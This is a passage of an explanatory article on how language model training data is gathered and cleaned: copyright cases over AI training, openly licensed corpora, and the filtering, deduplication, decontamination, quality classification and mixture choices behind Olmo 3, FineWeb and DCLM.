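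People disagree about how far the Thomson Reuters v. Ross ruling reaches. *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the view of the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. The ruling appeals to them because Ross lost even though it never showed users a headnote and its output was public court text. A company therefore can't rely on its copying having happened out of sight during training.

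AI companies can reply that the case has little to do with chatbots. The court stressed that Ross's tool was not generative AI, and Thomson Reuters itself asked the judges in its brief not to decide the question for all AI, according to Practice Source's *Thomson Reuters blasts appeal in dispute over Westlaw copying*. Jake Linford, a law professor at Florida State University, told Jahner before the ruling that a Thomson Reuters win would be easy for AI developers to "cabin", or confine to its facts. Some critics also think the court was wrong. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) objects to the court's handling of merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

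The narrower reading fits the facts better, at least for novels, because Ross wanted to do what Westlaw does, while a general chatbot does many things that a novel doesn't. News is harder for the AI companies to defend, since people may well ask a chatbot about current events instead of reading a newspaper. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says copyright lawyers expect other litigants to test the court's reasoning almost immediately. The ruling binds federal trial courts in Delaware, New Jersey, Pennsylvania and the US Virgin Islands, but not those in New York or California, where the largest AI cases are.

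### The case against OpenAI

The New York case may settle more. In April 2025 a judicial panel combined a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI and Microsoft, including those of the Authors Guild and the New York Times, before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September 2026 to decide on fair use without a trial. He had not ruled by mid-November. The publishers are asserting rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

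On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. Unions of actors and screenwriters, music companies and ProPublica back the plaintiffs. The American Library Association and the Authors Alliance back OpenAI, as do the technology trade groups, so the sides don't divide neatly into creators and technology companies. OpenAI also cites a brief from the US government. The Wikimedia Foundation, whose encyclopedia is in most training corpora, supports neither party.

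A central argument concerns the licensing deals described above. The Copyright Alliance (2026) argues in its brief that a robust market for training licences exists, so a company that copies without paying deprives owners of income they could have had. The lower court in *Ross* had accepted a version of this argument, concluding that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Ballard Spahr, 2025).

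Law professor Matthew Sag argues in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (2026) that owners have no right to control the market for a transformative use, and that a licence signed to gain access or avoid a lawsuit doesn't prove there is a broader market. Counting unpaid licence fees as a loss to owners is circular, because the fees are owed only if training isn't fair use. The existence of licensing deals therefore can't settle whether training is fair use.

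Sag also argues that licensing at internet scale is impossible. He is probably right about the open web, since a single monthly crawl covers about 40 million hosts and the owners of many pages can't be found. But his argument is weaker for books and news, where a few hundred companies control much of the commercially valuable text. The *Bartz* administrator reached rights holders for 99.5% of the listed books, and the New York Times, which is suing OpenAI, licenses its articles to Amazon. A court could require developers to pay for such collections without requiring them to negotiate with every blogger.

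### Europe's opt-out

A 2019 EU directive allows text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of material, on anything the miner can lawfully access, unless the copyright owner has opted out in advance. For material on the public web, the opt-out should be machine-readable. Research organisations may mine for scientific purposes even if the owner has opted out. The EU's AI Act requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting these opt-outs.

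A case in Hamburg tested what form a refusal must take. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION, a German non-profit that had downloaded one of his pictures while building a free index of billions of images and captions. The website's terms of use, written in ordinary English, forbade automated copying. LAION won in September 2024 under the research exception. A higher court upheld the result in December 2025 and also held that Kneschke had not shown that the terms were machine-readable in 2021, when LAION copied the picture. A similar notice might count as machine-readable today, since language models can read terms of use.

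In November 2025, a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, the German music-rights society. GEMA had shown that ChatGPT could reproduce the lyrics of nine well-known songs from simple prompts. The court held that the model's weights therefore contained copies of the lyrics, and that the mining exception, which allows copying for analysis, did not cover copies that remain in a finished model. The ruling was open to appeal. If other courts follow it, a developer could be liable for what its model has memorised even if it respected every opt-out.

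### Can openly licensed text replace the rest?

A developer could avoid most of these disputes by using only text whose owners allow reuse or whose copyright has expired. Programmers publish a lot of code that others may reuse. BigCode, an open research project, built The Stack from public repositories, at first keeping only files with permissive licences, which let anyone reuse the code if they keep the author's notice. The second version added files with no stated licence, and programmers could ask BigCode to remove their work. Models that reproduce licensed code often leave out the notice, so training on even permissively licensed code carries some legal risk.

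Scholarly papers need more care, since many are free to read but not to republish. Old books are simpler, because copyright in the United States has expired on everything published before 1931. *Institutional Books 1.0* (Cargnelutti, Brobston and colleagues, 2025) describes 983,004 public-domain volumes from Harvard's library, which Google had scanned years earlier. They contain 242 billion tokens, though much of the text dates from the nineteenth century and the scanning software misread some of it.

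Two projects combine many such sources. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Rosas Hinostroza and colleagues, 2025), led by the French company Pleias, has about 2 trillion tokens, and historical books and newspapers make up the largest part. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) describes 8 terabytes of text from 30 sources, including code, patents, court opinions, papers and transcripts of openly licensed videos. EleutherAI, which had earlier released The Pile, led the project. The team accepted only licences that allow any use, including commercial. It also tried to screen out "licence laundering", in which someone posts another person's work under an open licence they had no right to grant.

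Kandpal and colleagues trained two models, both called Comma, to find out whether this was enough to train a good one. Each has 7 billion weights. One was trained on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The second is a reasonable comparison for Meta's Llama 2 7B, released in 2023, which has the same size and training length. Scores here are rounded.

| Test | Comma, 2 trillion tokens | Llama 2 7B |
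|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic and professional knowledge) | 50% | 46% |
| HumanEval (short programming problems) | 44% | 26% |
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | 64% | 76% |

Comma did better on academic knowledge and code, which openly licensed sources cover well. It did worse at predicting how everyday scenes continue, probably because few people put an open licence on a blog post about hobbies or a guide to fixing a bicycle. In a separate test, the team trained small models on equal amounts of text from different corpora. Models trained on the Common Pile did better than those trained on earlier openly licensed collections, but worse overall than those trained on FineWeb, a filtered set of ordinary web pages.

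Openly licensed text was therefore enough to match a commercial model from two years earlier, but not the best models of similar size in 2025. Qwen3 8B, from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored about 77% on MMLU. Much of that gap may come from the amount of training text, since Alibaba used 36 trillion tokens and the Comma team had to repeat some of its sources many times to reach 2 trillion. The experiment can't separate the effect of using less text from that of using different text.

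Apertus, a family of models that Swiss universities released in September 2025, was trained on ordinary web pages, but its developers removed sites that had opted out of AI crawling, even from crawls made before the opt-out. This is a much weaker requirement than an open licence, because a site that hasn't objected may still be full of copyrighted work. The remaining text was enough to train a 70-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens.

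## How is raw web text cleaned?

Even text that a developer is free to use needs a lot of cleaning before training. Most of a saved web page is code, many pages are spam or nearly empty, and an archive built from repeated crawls contains many copies of the same articles. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues published a document count for each cleaning step, starting with every document in 104 Common Crawl archives.

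| Step | Documents left | Share of the original |
|---|---|---|
| Raw documents | 252.6 billion | 100% |
| Filtering by rules | 38.8 billion | 15.4% |
| Removing exact copies | 12.8 billion | 5.1% |
| Removing near-copies | 9.8 billion | 3.9% |
| Removing repeated passages | 9.7 billion | 3.8% |

Under 4% of the documents survived. The last three steps mostly removed extra copies of text that the team kept, so the discarded documents weren't all worthless.

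### From HTML to text

A server sends a page as HTML, the code that tells a browser what to display and where. The file for a bread recipe might contain forty lines of recipe among a thousand lines of menus, cookie notices, advertisements and links to other recipes. A model trained on the whole file would mostly learn to predict that surrounding text. Developers use an extractor, a program that estimates which part of the file is the main text and discards the rest. It relies on clues such as the HTML tags and the proportion of words that are links.

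Common Crawl's ready-made text, distributed as WET files, keeps many of the web pages' menus. While building FineWeb, an open corpus of 15 trillion tokens, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (*The FineWeb Datasets*, 2024) compared WET text with text that an extractor called Trafilatura had taken from the original pages. They trained small models that differed only in their data, and the models trained on Trafilatura's text did clearly better.

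Extractors also differ in how much they keep. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) compared several on the same 10,000 archive files. Trafilatura produced 35.5 billion English tokens in 47 hours, while Resiliparse produced 54.6 billion in under 7 hours. Small models trained on equal amounts of text averaged 43.3 on a set of benchmarks with Trafilatura's output and 40.9 with Resiliparse's, so the extra text was probably lower in quality. The Olmo team used Resiliparse, partly because an earlier open project, DCLM, had already run it on many of the same crawls. This choice left more for the later steps to clean up.

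### Filtering by rules

The next step applies simple rules, which take so little computation that they can be run on hundreds of billions of documents. The percentages below are shares of the whole raw collection.

| Rule | What it removes | Share removed |
|---|---|---|
| Address | Pages whose web address contains a blocked word, mainly adult sites and spam | 1% |
| Length | Very short and very long documents | 40% |
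| Symbols | Documents with too few letters and digits | 22% |
| Repetition | Documents that repeat the same text over and over | 13% |
| Lines | Documents with almost nothing left after the software deletes bad lines | 3% |
| Language | Documents that don't seem to be in English | 2% |
| Sentences | Documents with fewer than five sentences, or with at least 20% suspicious ones | 4% |

The first step checks each page's address against a blocklist, which doesn't require the page's text. The blocklist has to be fairly precise, since one that banned every address containing "sex" would also remove sites with "Essex" in their address.

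The length rule removed the most. Many pages contain only a login form, an error message or a photo caption, and a model learns little from predicting ten words without context. Extremely long documents are often lists or database output. The symbol rule catches garbled files and leftover code, while the repetition rule catches pages that repeat "cheap hotel deals" two hundred times to attract search engines. Within documents, the line rule deletes lines that are mostly digits or contain stock phrases such as "items in cart". The sentence rule checks for too many capital letters and for known patterns of junk.

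The team identified each document's language with fastText, a small, fast classifier trained to recognise the words and groups of letters typical of each language. They kept documents that scored at least 0.65 for English on a scale from 0 to 1. Because this check is slower than the other rules, they ran it near the end, when fewer documents were left.

The order of the rules affects the percentages, because each rule can only remove pages that the earlier ones kept. Much of the web isn't in English, yet the language rule removed just 2% of the collection. Earlier rules had probably removed many foreign-language pages by accident. For example, a rule that counts words by the spaces between them will treat a long article in Chinese as a very short document.

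All this filtering, including scoring the surviving documents for quality, cost about $11,300 in rented computing. That is under 1% of the cost of training the larger Olmo 3 model. A developer can easily afford it, but choosing thresholds that don't throw away good text is harder.

Common filtering rules can easily reject a page of algebra. Many developers have copied their rules from Gopher, a 2021 language model from DeepMind, including one that rejects a document if its proportion of alphabetic text is below 0.8. *CuraWeb* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lowered this threshold to 0.26, dropped five other rules, and exempted pages about mathematics, science and code from the rules altogether. This kept 34.2 billion of 39.1 billion documents, whereas the traditional rules would have kept 12.7 billion.

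Li and colleagues at the Chinese delivery company Meituan then used a small model to remove another 11 billion documents that were incoherent, incomplete, unsafe or badly written. In a test, this combination kept roughly twice as much text as filtering by rules alone, and models trained on that text performed about as well. The traditional thresholds had therefore removed a lot of usable material.

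A filtering rule can improve a model and still remove too much text. C4, a corpus that Google built from a single 2019 crawl, leaves out every line that doesn't end in a punctuation mark. Penedo and colleagues found that this rule raised scores on a test about everyday situations more than any other single C4 rule, but it removed about 30% of the tokens. The other C4 rules together did better than the punctuation rule alone and removed only about 7%.

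Deleting bad lines instead of whole documents can preserve more text. In tests by Gowtham and colleagues, a standard set of rules for filtering whole documents reduced one sample from 42.4 billion tokens to 23.4 billion. A version that filtered more by line kept 27.2 billion, and a small model trained on the result performed slightly better. That version also had several extra rules, so deleting lines may not explain all of the improvement.

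### Why remove copies?

Duplicate text wastes training and encourages memorisation. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word passage about wedding decorations more than 60,000 times in the C4 corpus, even though Google had already removed duplicate paragraphs. They trained models with 1.5 billion weights on C4 with and without its duplicates. When the model trained with duplicates generated text without a prompt, over 1% of its tokens belonged to passages copied from the training data. Removing duplicates cut that rate about tenfold and didn't make the model worse at predicting new text.

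Copies can also make a model look better than it is. Developers set aside some text to test how well a model predicts documents it wasn't trained on, but in standard datasets, more than 4% of that test text overlapped with the training text.

Removing duplicate text reduces memorisation but doesn't eliminate it. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) confirmed the reduction and noted that any deduplication method fast enough to run on hundreds of gigabytes will miss some copies.

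### Exact copies

To find exact copies, the software computes a number called a hash from each document's text. Identical texts always have the same hash, and different texts almost never do, so the software only has to look for repeated hashes. The Olmo team did this within each crawl and then across all 104. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were copies, many of them from repeated visits to the same pages.

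### How MinHash finds near-copies

Changing one character in a document changes its hash completely, so exact matching misses copies of a page that differ only in the date at the bottom. *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (2023) gives the example of licences that are identical except for a few names. In C4, Lee and colleagues found two nearly identical flight advertisements, one for Halifax to Basel and the other for Kahului to Dubrovnik.

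MinHash, which the computer scientist Andrei Broder introduced in 1997, finds such pairs. It treats a document as a set of short overlapping word sequences. FineWeb uses sequences of five words, but three are enough for an example:

- Text A: "feed the starter with flour and water every morning"
- Text B: "feed the starter with flour and water every evening"

Each text contains seven sequences, beginning with "feed the starter" and "the starter with". The texts share six sequences and contain eight distinct ones in total. Their Jaccard similarity, s, is the number of shared sequences divided by the total number of distinct sequences, so here s = 6/8 = 0.75. Changing a word in the middle lowers s more, because that word appears in three sequences. If text B had "rye" in place of "flour" and still ended in "morning", s would be 4/10 = 0.4.

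The 12.8 billion documents left after exact matching form about 82 billion billion pairs, too many to compare one by one. MinHash avoids computing s for every pair by giving each document a short signature that preserves information about similarity.

To make the signature, the software applies a hash function to every sequence in the document and keeps only the smallest hash. The probability that two documents have the same smallest hash is s. Each of the eight sequences in the example is equally likely to have the smallest hash, and the two texts' smallest hashes match only if that sequence is one of the six they share, so the probability is 6/8.

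One number is weak evidence, so the software repeats the process with different hash functions. FineWeb uses 112. It divides the resulting numbers into b = 14 bands of r = 8 and treats two documents as a match if all eight numbers agree in at least one band. The software can find these matches without comparing every pair, by grouping documents that share all eight numbers in a band.

The probability of a match follows in three steps:

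1. All r numbers in a particular band agree with probability s^r.
2. No band agrees completely with probability (1 − s^r)^b.
3. At least one band agrees with probability 1 − (1 − s^r)^b.

For s = 0.75, the chance that any one band matches is s^8, or about 0.10. The chance that all 14 bands fail is about 0.90^14, or 0.23, so MinHash catches the pair 77% of the time. The table gives results for other similarities, and for the settings that the Olmo team used on web pages and that Lee and colleagues used in 2021.

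| Similarity s | FineWeb (14 bands of 8) | Olmo 3 web pages (26 bands of 11) | 2021 experiments (450 bands of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 0.75 | 77% | 67% | 76% |
| 0.8 | 92% | 90% | Over 99% |
| 0.9 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |

More hashes make the cutoff sharper, but the 2021 setting needs 9,000 per document, about 80 times as many as FineWeb uses. Developers also disagree about what counts as a near-copy. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), which describes a model from the Chinese retailer JD.com, uses sequences of seven words and a similarity threshold of 0.9, so it keeps many pairs that FineWeb would probably treat as duplicates. Two corpora labelled "deduplicated" may therefore contain quite different amounts of repetition.

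MinHash can also group documents that are not very similar, because if A matches C and C matches B, it puts all three in one cluster. To address this, the Olmo team checked the actual similarity of every pair in clusters of fewer than 500 documents and ran a stricter version of MinHash on larger ones. It kept the most recently crawled version of each duplicate. To make the job manageable, the team had split the collection into 32 parts and processed each separately, so two near-copies in different parts could both survive.

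### Repeated passages

Two different articles from one newspaper may end with the same 200-word subscription notice. MinHash won't match the articles, since most of their text differs. To find such repeated passages, the Olmo team used a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. For the word "banana", the sorted list is "a", "ana", "anana", "banana", "na", "nana". The repeated "ana" appears at the start of two neighbouring entries. Two copies of a subscription notice likewise end up next to each other, so one pass through the list finds them.

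The team removed repeated passages of at least 500 bytes, about 80 English words, but kept at least one copy of each. It also removed short pieces of text between repeated passages, such as a date in the middle of a copyright notice. This step removed 14% of the text but hardly any whole documents. The average document in the final pool has under 4 kilobytes of text, compared with around 185 kilobytes for a raw page in the August 2026 crawl.

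### Copies that use different words

For CuraWeb, Li and colleagues removed exact copies near the start instead of after applying the rules. They began with 184.9 billion documents from 2013 to 2024, much the same period as Olmo 3, and found only 41.4 billion unique ones. Deduplication left 6.4 billion, or 3.5% of the original total. That is close to Olmo 3's 3.8%, but the starting points may differ, since the CuraWeb team lists its English filter before the first count.

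MinHash removed about two-thirds of the documents it processed for CuraWeb, compared with 23% for Olmo 3. Some of this difference may be because Olmo 3's data was split into 32 parts and MinHash was run on each part separately. If so, Olmo 3's final pool still contains many near-copies.

The CuraWeb team then looked for documents that were similar in meaning. It used a model to turn each document into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts about similar things. This caught groups of pages, such as salary calculators for each US state, that share a structure but differ in too many words and figures for MinHash to match them. In a test, leaving out this step produced a worse language model.

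Identifying duplicates by meaning causes more mistakes, however. Two papers on the same branch of chemistry may have very similar embeddings but different findings. When the team had GPT-4o check pairs with a similarity of 0.99 or more, 37.5% weren't real duplicates. The team therefore deleted a document only if it had several close matches, which lowered the error rate to 28%, still high for a step that removed 1.5 billion documents.

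### When removing copies backfires

Removing near-copies across all 96 of FineWeb's crawls hardly improved the models trained on the text, compared with leaving all the duplicates in. The FineWeb team had expected it to give the best corpus. They started with the newest crawl and worked backwards, deleting any document that matched one they had already kept, which reduced 36 trillion tokens to 4 trillion.

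To find out why, Penedo and colleagues took a 2013 crawl that had lost about 90% of its text in the process. They trained one model on the surviving text and another on the deleted text, after removing duplicates within the deleted text. The model trained on the deleted text did better. The surviving text contained more advertisements, lists of keywords and badly formatted pages.

Deduplication can reduce the share of good text in a dataset, because good pages often stay online for years and crawlers capture them repeatedly, while a spam page may disappear after a month. Suppose an archive has 50 captures of one good article and single captures of 50 different spam pages. Deduplication reduces the share of good documents from half to one in 51.

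The FineWeb team settled on removing duplicates within each crawl but not between crawls. This left 20 trillion tokens and produced better models. The researchers suspect that most of the benefit comes from deleting clusters of hundreds of thousands of copies, and that deleting small clusters can do harm.

The Olmo team removed duplicates across all crawls, then deliberately repeated the documents with the highest quality scores. This lets developers control which documents a model is trained on more than once, though the results depend on how good the scores are.

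Other teams use the number of copies as a sign of quality. *FineWeb2* (2025), which extends FineWeb's methods to other languages, keeps one document from each cluster and records the cluster's size, so the team can decide later how often to repeat the document in training. This helped even in languages where deduplication had little effect. *K2-V2* (2025), on an open model from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in Abu Dhabi, takes a similar approach but warns that the number of copies is only an indirect sign of quality. Its small clusters were often pages that someone had kept up to date for years, such as a staff list. Clusters of 1,000 or more were mostly disclaimers and terms and conditions, which are not worth repeating.

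### Personal data

Some personal data has a recognisable form. For example, a program can find most email addresses by searching for an @ sign and a domain name, then replace them with a placeholder. This keeps the rest of the page. The K2-V2 team reports that its removal of personal data eliminated almost no documents.

A name next to an employer is harder to filter, because it may be private in one document and public in another. The Olmo team faced this problem with its academic PDFs. It would make no sense to remove a conference paper for listing its authors' names and workplaces, but a bank statement containing the same two facts clearly doesn't belong in training data. The team therefore asked whether each document was of a type "intended for public dissemination".

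Human annotators helped decide which types of document were unsuitable and which personal details to look for. One language model then examined the first page of each PDF for sensitive details, such as government ID numbers, logins, or medical information about a named person. A smaller model examined the first 5,000 characters to identify the type of document. The software removed PDFs that contained personal details and weren't of a public type. This removed 4.9% of the PDFs and left 148 million.

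The method can miss a list of patients in an appendix because neither model processed the whole document. It was also applied only to the PDFs. Ettinger and colleagues list no equivalent step in the web pipeline, although web pages supplied most of the training text.

### Benchmark questions

A benchmark is a set of test questions for comparing models. Many benchmarks are public, and people copy them into web pages and other datasets. If a model has trained on the questions and answers, a high score may reflect memory rather than ability. Decontamination removes this material from the training data.

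The Olmo team removed benchmark questions from its midtraining and long-document data but not from the main web pool, so some may remain in the pretraining data. To justify this choice, the team cited evidence that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

The team's software takes short word sequences from each training document at regular intervals and checks whether any benchmark contains them. When it finds a match, it examines the text on both sides and measures how much of the benchmark question appears there, giving more weight to rare sequences. A match with the answer can confirm a match with the question, but the question counts most, because an encyclopedia article stating that the Eiffel Tower dates from 1889 is legitimate training text even if a benchmark asks for the year.

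Most of the contamination came from existing collections of training examples, some of which contained complete test sets. The team trained matching models with and without the contaminated text. Removing it lowered scores on several benchmarks, including DROP, a reading test. But the team also removed more than 60,000 of DROP's official practice questions, so the lower score doesn't prove that the model trained on the contaminated text had memorised the answers. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the model did better without the contaminated text, possibly because the leaked problems were in a different format from the test and so were poor training material.

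Matching can also remove uncontaminated text, since a common phrase may appear in a benchmark. The JoyAI team found that its decontamination was deleting too much, so it added a list of word sequences for the software to ignore.

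## How is good text chosen and mixed?

The Olmo 3 team still had 9.7 billion web documents after cleaning, and many of them were poor training material. A hotel's press release can be unique and in perfect English, yet a model would learn very little from it. Developers therefore rank the remaining text by quality, then decide how much of each topic and source to use.

### How a quality classifier works

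A quality classifier is a small model that scores documents. Developers usually train it to distinguish documents they consider good from ordinary web pages. It can then score billions of documents without anyone having to read them. Documents score higher the more they resemble the good examples, so the choice of examples determines what counts as quality in practice.

For GPT-3, OpenAI's good examples included Wikipedia, books and pages linked in popular Reddit posts. *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data* (2021) tested this kind of classifier at different levels of strictness. On most of the tests that showed a clear trend, models improved as the filter discarded more text, then got worse. The paper's explanation is that the classifier measures how closely text resembles its examples, which is only loosely related to how useful the text is, and this difference matters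 more as filtering gets stricter.

### FineWeb-Edu: copying a model's grades

For FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb, Penedo and colleagues had Meta's Llama 3 70B grade 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, adding up points for separate criteria. They instructed the model to focus on primary and middle school knowledge so that it wouldn't favour highly technical pages.

Grading all 15 trillion tokens with such a large model would have cost too much, so the team trained a much smaller one to predict its grades. They took an existing embedding model with 110 million weights, which turns a page into a list of numbers, and fitted a simple formula that converts those numbers into a grade. They used 410,000 of the graded pages for fitting and the other 50,000 for testing, where the classifier had an F1 score of 82% for picking out pages with a grade of at least 3. F1 is high only if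 the classifier finds most of the pages Llama would have picked and few others. Running the classifier on all of FineWeb took 6,000 chip-hours, or about $12,000 at the price assumed for Olmo 3.

The team kept pages with a grade of 3 or more, which left 1.3 trillion tokens, about 9% of FineWeb. They then trained models with 1.71 billion weights on 350 billion tokens from each corpus. Training on FineWeb-Edu instead of FineWeb raised the score on MMLU from 33% to 37%, and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%. Guessing gives 25% on MMLU, so the margin over guessing rose from 8 points to 12. But both benchmarks consist of exam questions, and the filter selects pages that resemble school material, so it should do best on these tests.

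### DCLM: looking for good explanations

*DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a competition, DCLM, in which everyone uses the same training code and model sizes, so that only the data differs. The paper's own entry uses fastText, a fast classifier that developers also use to identify languages. In effect, it learns a weight for every word and pair of neighbouring words, then averages the weights across a document.

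The good examples came from OpenHermes 2.5, a synthetic collection of instructions with answers, and from highly rated posts on ExplainLikeImFive, a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. The bad examples were random web pages. As *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) points out, this choice of good examples favours text that reads like an answer to a question over text that reads like an encyclopedia.

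In the first experiment, with models of 1.4 billion weights trained on 28.8 billion tokens, the classifier raised the average score on 22 tests from 27.5 to 30.2, on a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Asking a language model whether each page would be useful gave 28.6. Choosing pages that many others link to gave 26.1, which is lower than the 27.5 scored without any selection.

The team then varied the good examples used to train each classifier, and tested them by training models with 6.9 billion weights on 138 billion tokens. Each classifier kept the top 10% of documents.

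| Good examples | Average score |
|---|---|
| OpenHermes and ExplainLikeImFive | 41.0 |
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, roughly as for GPT-3 | 37.5 |
| Wikipedia | 35.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 34.7 |

RefinedWeb, an open corpus built without a quality classifier, scored 36.9 at the same scale. Selecting pages that resemble Wikipedia may therefore be worse than using no classifier, even though most people would probably call Wikipedia good text.

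DCLM also compared its corpus with FineWeb-Edu by training models of the same size on 276 billion tokens of each. The model trained on DCLM's corpus scored 50.8% on MMLU, and the one trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37.3%. Some of that gap may come from format, since training on text full of questions and answers helps prepare a model for a question-based test.

### Who judges the classifier?

Developers mostly judge a classifier by the benchmark scores of models trained on the text it selects. Li, Fang and colleagues found that people's judgments of quality had only limited value for identifying good training data.

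Developers who rely on benchmarks risk selecting text to suit the tests. Gowtham and colleagues added a second classifier to DCLM's, using web pages similar to the practice questions of nine benchmarks as its examples of good text. They kept any page that either classifier accepted. This yielded 50 billion tokens from one crawl instead of 40 billion, and a model with 3 billion weights scored slightly higher on MMLU, at 32.14% against 31.98%. The method doesn't leak test answers, but the team evaluated its models on the same nine benchmarks, so the results provide little evidence about abilities those benchmarks don't cover.

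### Choosing the proportions

A corpus made of only the highest-scoring pages would have too much text on the topics that the classifier tends to score highly. To control this, Ettinger and colleagues first sorted Olmo 3's web pages into 24 topics, such as politics, food and software development. They scored every page with a classifier like DCLM's, adding chatbot conversations to its examples of good text. They then divided each topic into 20 equal tiers by score, so a recipe was ranked only against other pages about food. This gave them 480 groups of documents to draw from.

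They set the topic proportions, or data mixture, with a method that Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe in detail:

1. Train many small models, each with 30 million weights, on 3 billion tokens. Each gets a different random mixture. The Olmo team trained about five models per topic, so 24 topics would need 120.
2. Test every model. Models this small get most questions wrong, so the team measured how much probability they gave to the correct answer, using the same kind of penalty as in training.
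3. For each test, fit a formula that predicts the penalty from the proportions.
4. Search for the mixture with the lowest average predicted penalty.

The formula is

penalty = c + exp(a₁p₁ + a₂p₂ + … + a₂₄p₂₄)

where p₁ to p₂₄ are the topics' shares of the mixture, and c and the a's are numbers fitted to the small models' results. Suppose software development has a = −2 on a programming test. Raising its share from 5% to 15% then multiplies the exponential part by exp(−0.2), or 0.82, if the topics it displaces have no effect on that test.

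Without a limit, the search might choose a mix that needs far more text on a topic than exists. Chen and colleagues cite research in which up to four passes over the same text did almost no harm, but further repetition brings less and less benefit. They therefore require that p ≤ kN/R, where p is the topic's share of the mix, N is the number of tokens available on the topic, R is the length of the training run in tokens and k is the maximum number of passes allowed. Olmo 3 had 34.1 billion tokens of mathematical web pages and a mix of 5.93 trillion tokens, so with k = 7 those pages could make up at most 4% of the mix.

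When Chen and colleagues relaxed this limit, the mixture changed considerably, with a larger share of software development text and a smaller share of literature. The earlier mixtures had apparently included so much literature partly because the more useful text had run out.

The search for Olmo 3's data mixture greatly increased the shares of science, mathematics and software. In a trial with models of 1 billion weights, the new proportions improved the average score, though scores on 13 of the 54 tests fell slightly. Optimising for only mathematics, code or general questions produced different mixtures, each better at its own target, so the best mixture depends on the choice of tests.

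The formula set only the topic proportions. To account for quality, the team used a separate curve for each topic. They dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of documents and repeated the rest more often the higher they scored, up to seven times for the top 5%. In small trials this worked better than keeping only the top 5%, 10%, 30% or 50%. A strict cutoff leaves so little text that a long training run has to repeat all of it many times.

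### Can such small models be trusted?

Chen and colleagues checked whether the small models ranked mixtures in the same order as models with 1 billion weights. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, was about 0.90 for models with 30 million weights but only 0.73 for models with 1 million.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Decouple Searching from Training*, are more sceptical of small-scale trials. They trained 96 models with 1.7 billion weights on 50 billion tokens each, then tried to reproduce the ranking with shorter runs. Rankings from runs of 2 billion tokens had an average correlation of 0.53 with the original, and just 0.12 on tests of general language ability. Benchmark scores are noisier than the penalty Chen and colleagues used, which may explain much of the disagreement.

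Their alternative is to train one model on each candidate dataset and average the models' weights. Averaging the weights of the mathematics and code models in a 70/30 ratio, for example, gives a proxy for a model trained on a 70/30 mixture of the two datasets. With seven single-dataset models trained on 30 billion tokens each, the correlation rose to 0.81, and the total training was slightly less than in the 2-billion-token runs. The developer can then test as many mixtures as they like without training another model.

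### What went into Olmo 3

The table compares the cleaned pool with the final pretraining mix. "Copies" is the number of tokens in the mix divided by the number in the pool.

| Source | Share of pool | Share of mix | Copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.6 |
| Science PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.8 |
| Code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers from arXiv, an online archive | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
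| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.7 |

The mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about 1.2% of the 252.6 billion the team started with. The 3.15 billion may include repeats, because the count for code clearly does (526 million files from a pool of 167 million).

Wikipedia's share is tiny mainly because Wikipedia is small. Even seven full copies would have made up only 0.4% of the mix. Leaving it near its natural share probably did little harm. When Li, Fang and colleagues replaced a third of a web corpus with Wikipedia, books, papers, code and technical questions, models trained on weakly filtered web text improved. The same replacement in their own filtered corpus lowered the average score from 31.1 to 29.9.

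### A different mixture for midtraining

Pretraining needs trillions of tokens, so a source with only a few hundred million barely affects it. Developers save small, valuable sources for midtraining, where they can make up a larger share. Olmo 3's 100 billion midtraining tokens were about 20% code, 19% mathematics, 14% questions and answers, 8% worked reasoning and 6% instructions with responses. The remaining third was web pages and PDFs, mostly selected for high quality, which kept the model from drifting too far from its earlier training.

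To test a new source, the team usually trained a partly finished model on 5 billion tokens from it and 5 billion from the web, then compared that model with one trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. They ran 80 of these short trials for mathematics, covering 25 sources, and used five of those sources. They then tested complete mixtures, because a source that helps on its own may displace other data.

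| Midtraining mixture | Mathematics | Code | General questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly questions and answers | 27.5 | 11.9 | 72.5 |
| Mostly mathematics, code and reasoning | 60.8 | 35.6 | 65.9 |
| Final mixture | 57.3 | 31.2 | 73.1 |

The final mixture lowered scores in mathematics and code by a few points but made the score on general questions much better. Very specialised text involved a similar trade-off. Problems modelled on the MATH benchmark raised scores on that benchmark faster than any other source, but lowered the score on MMLU.

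### Whose writing do filters remove?

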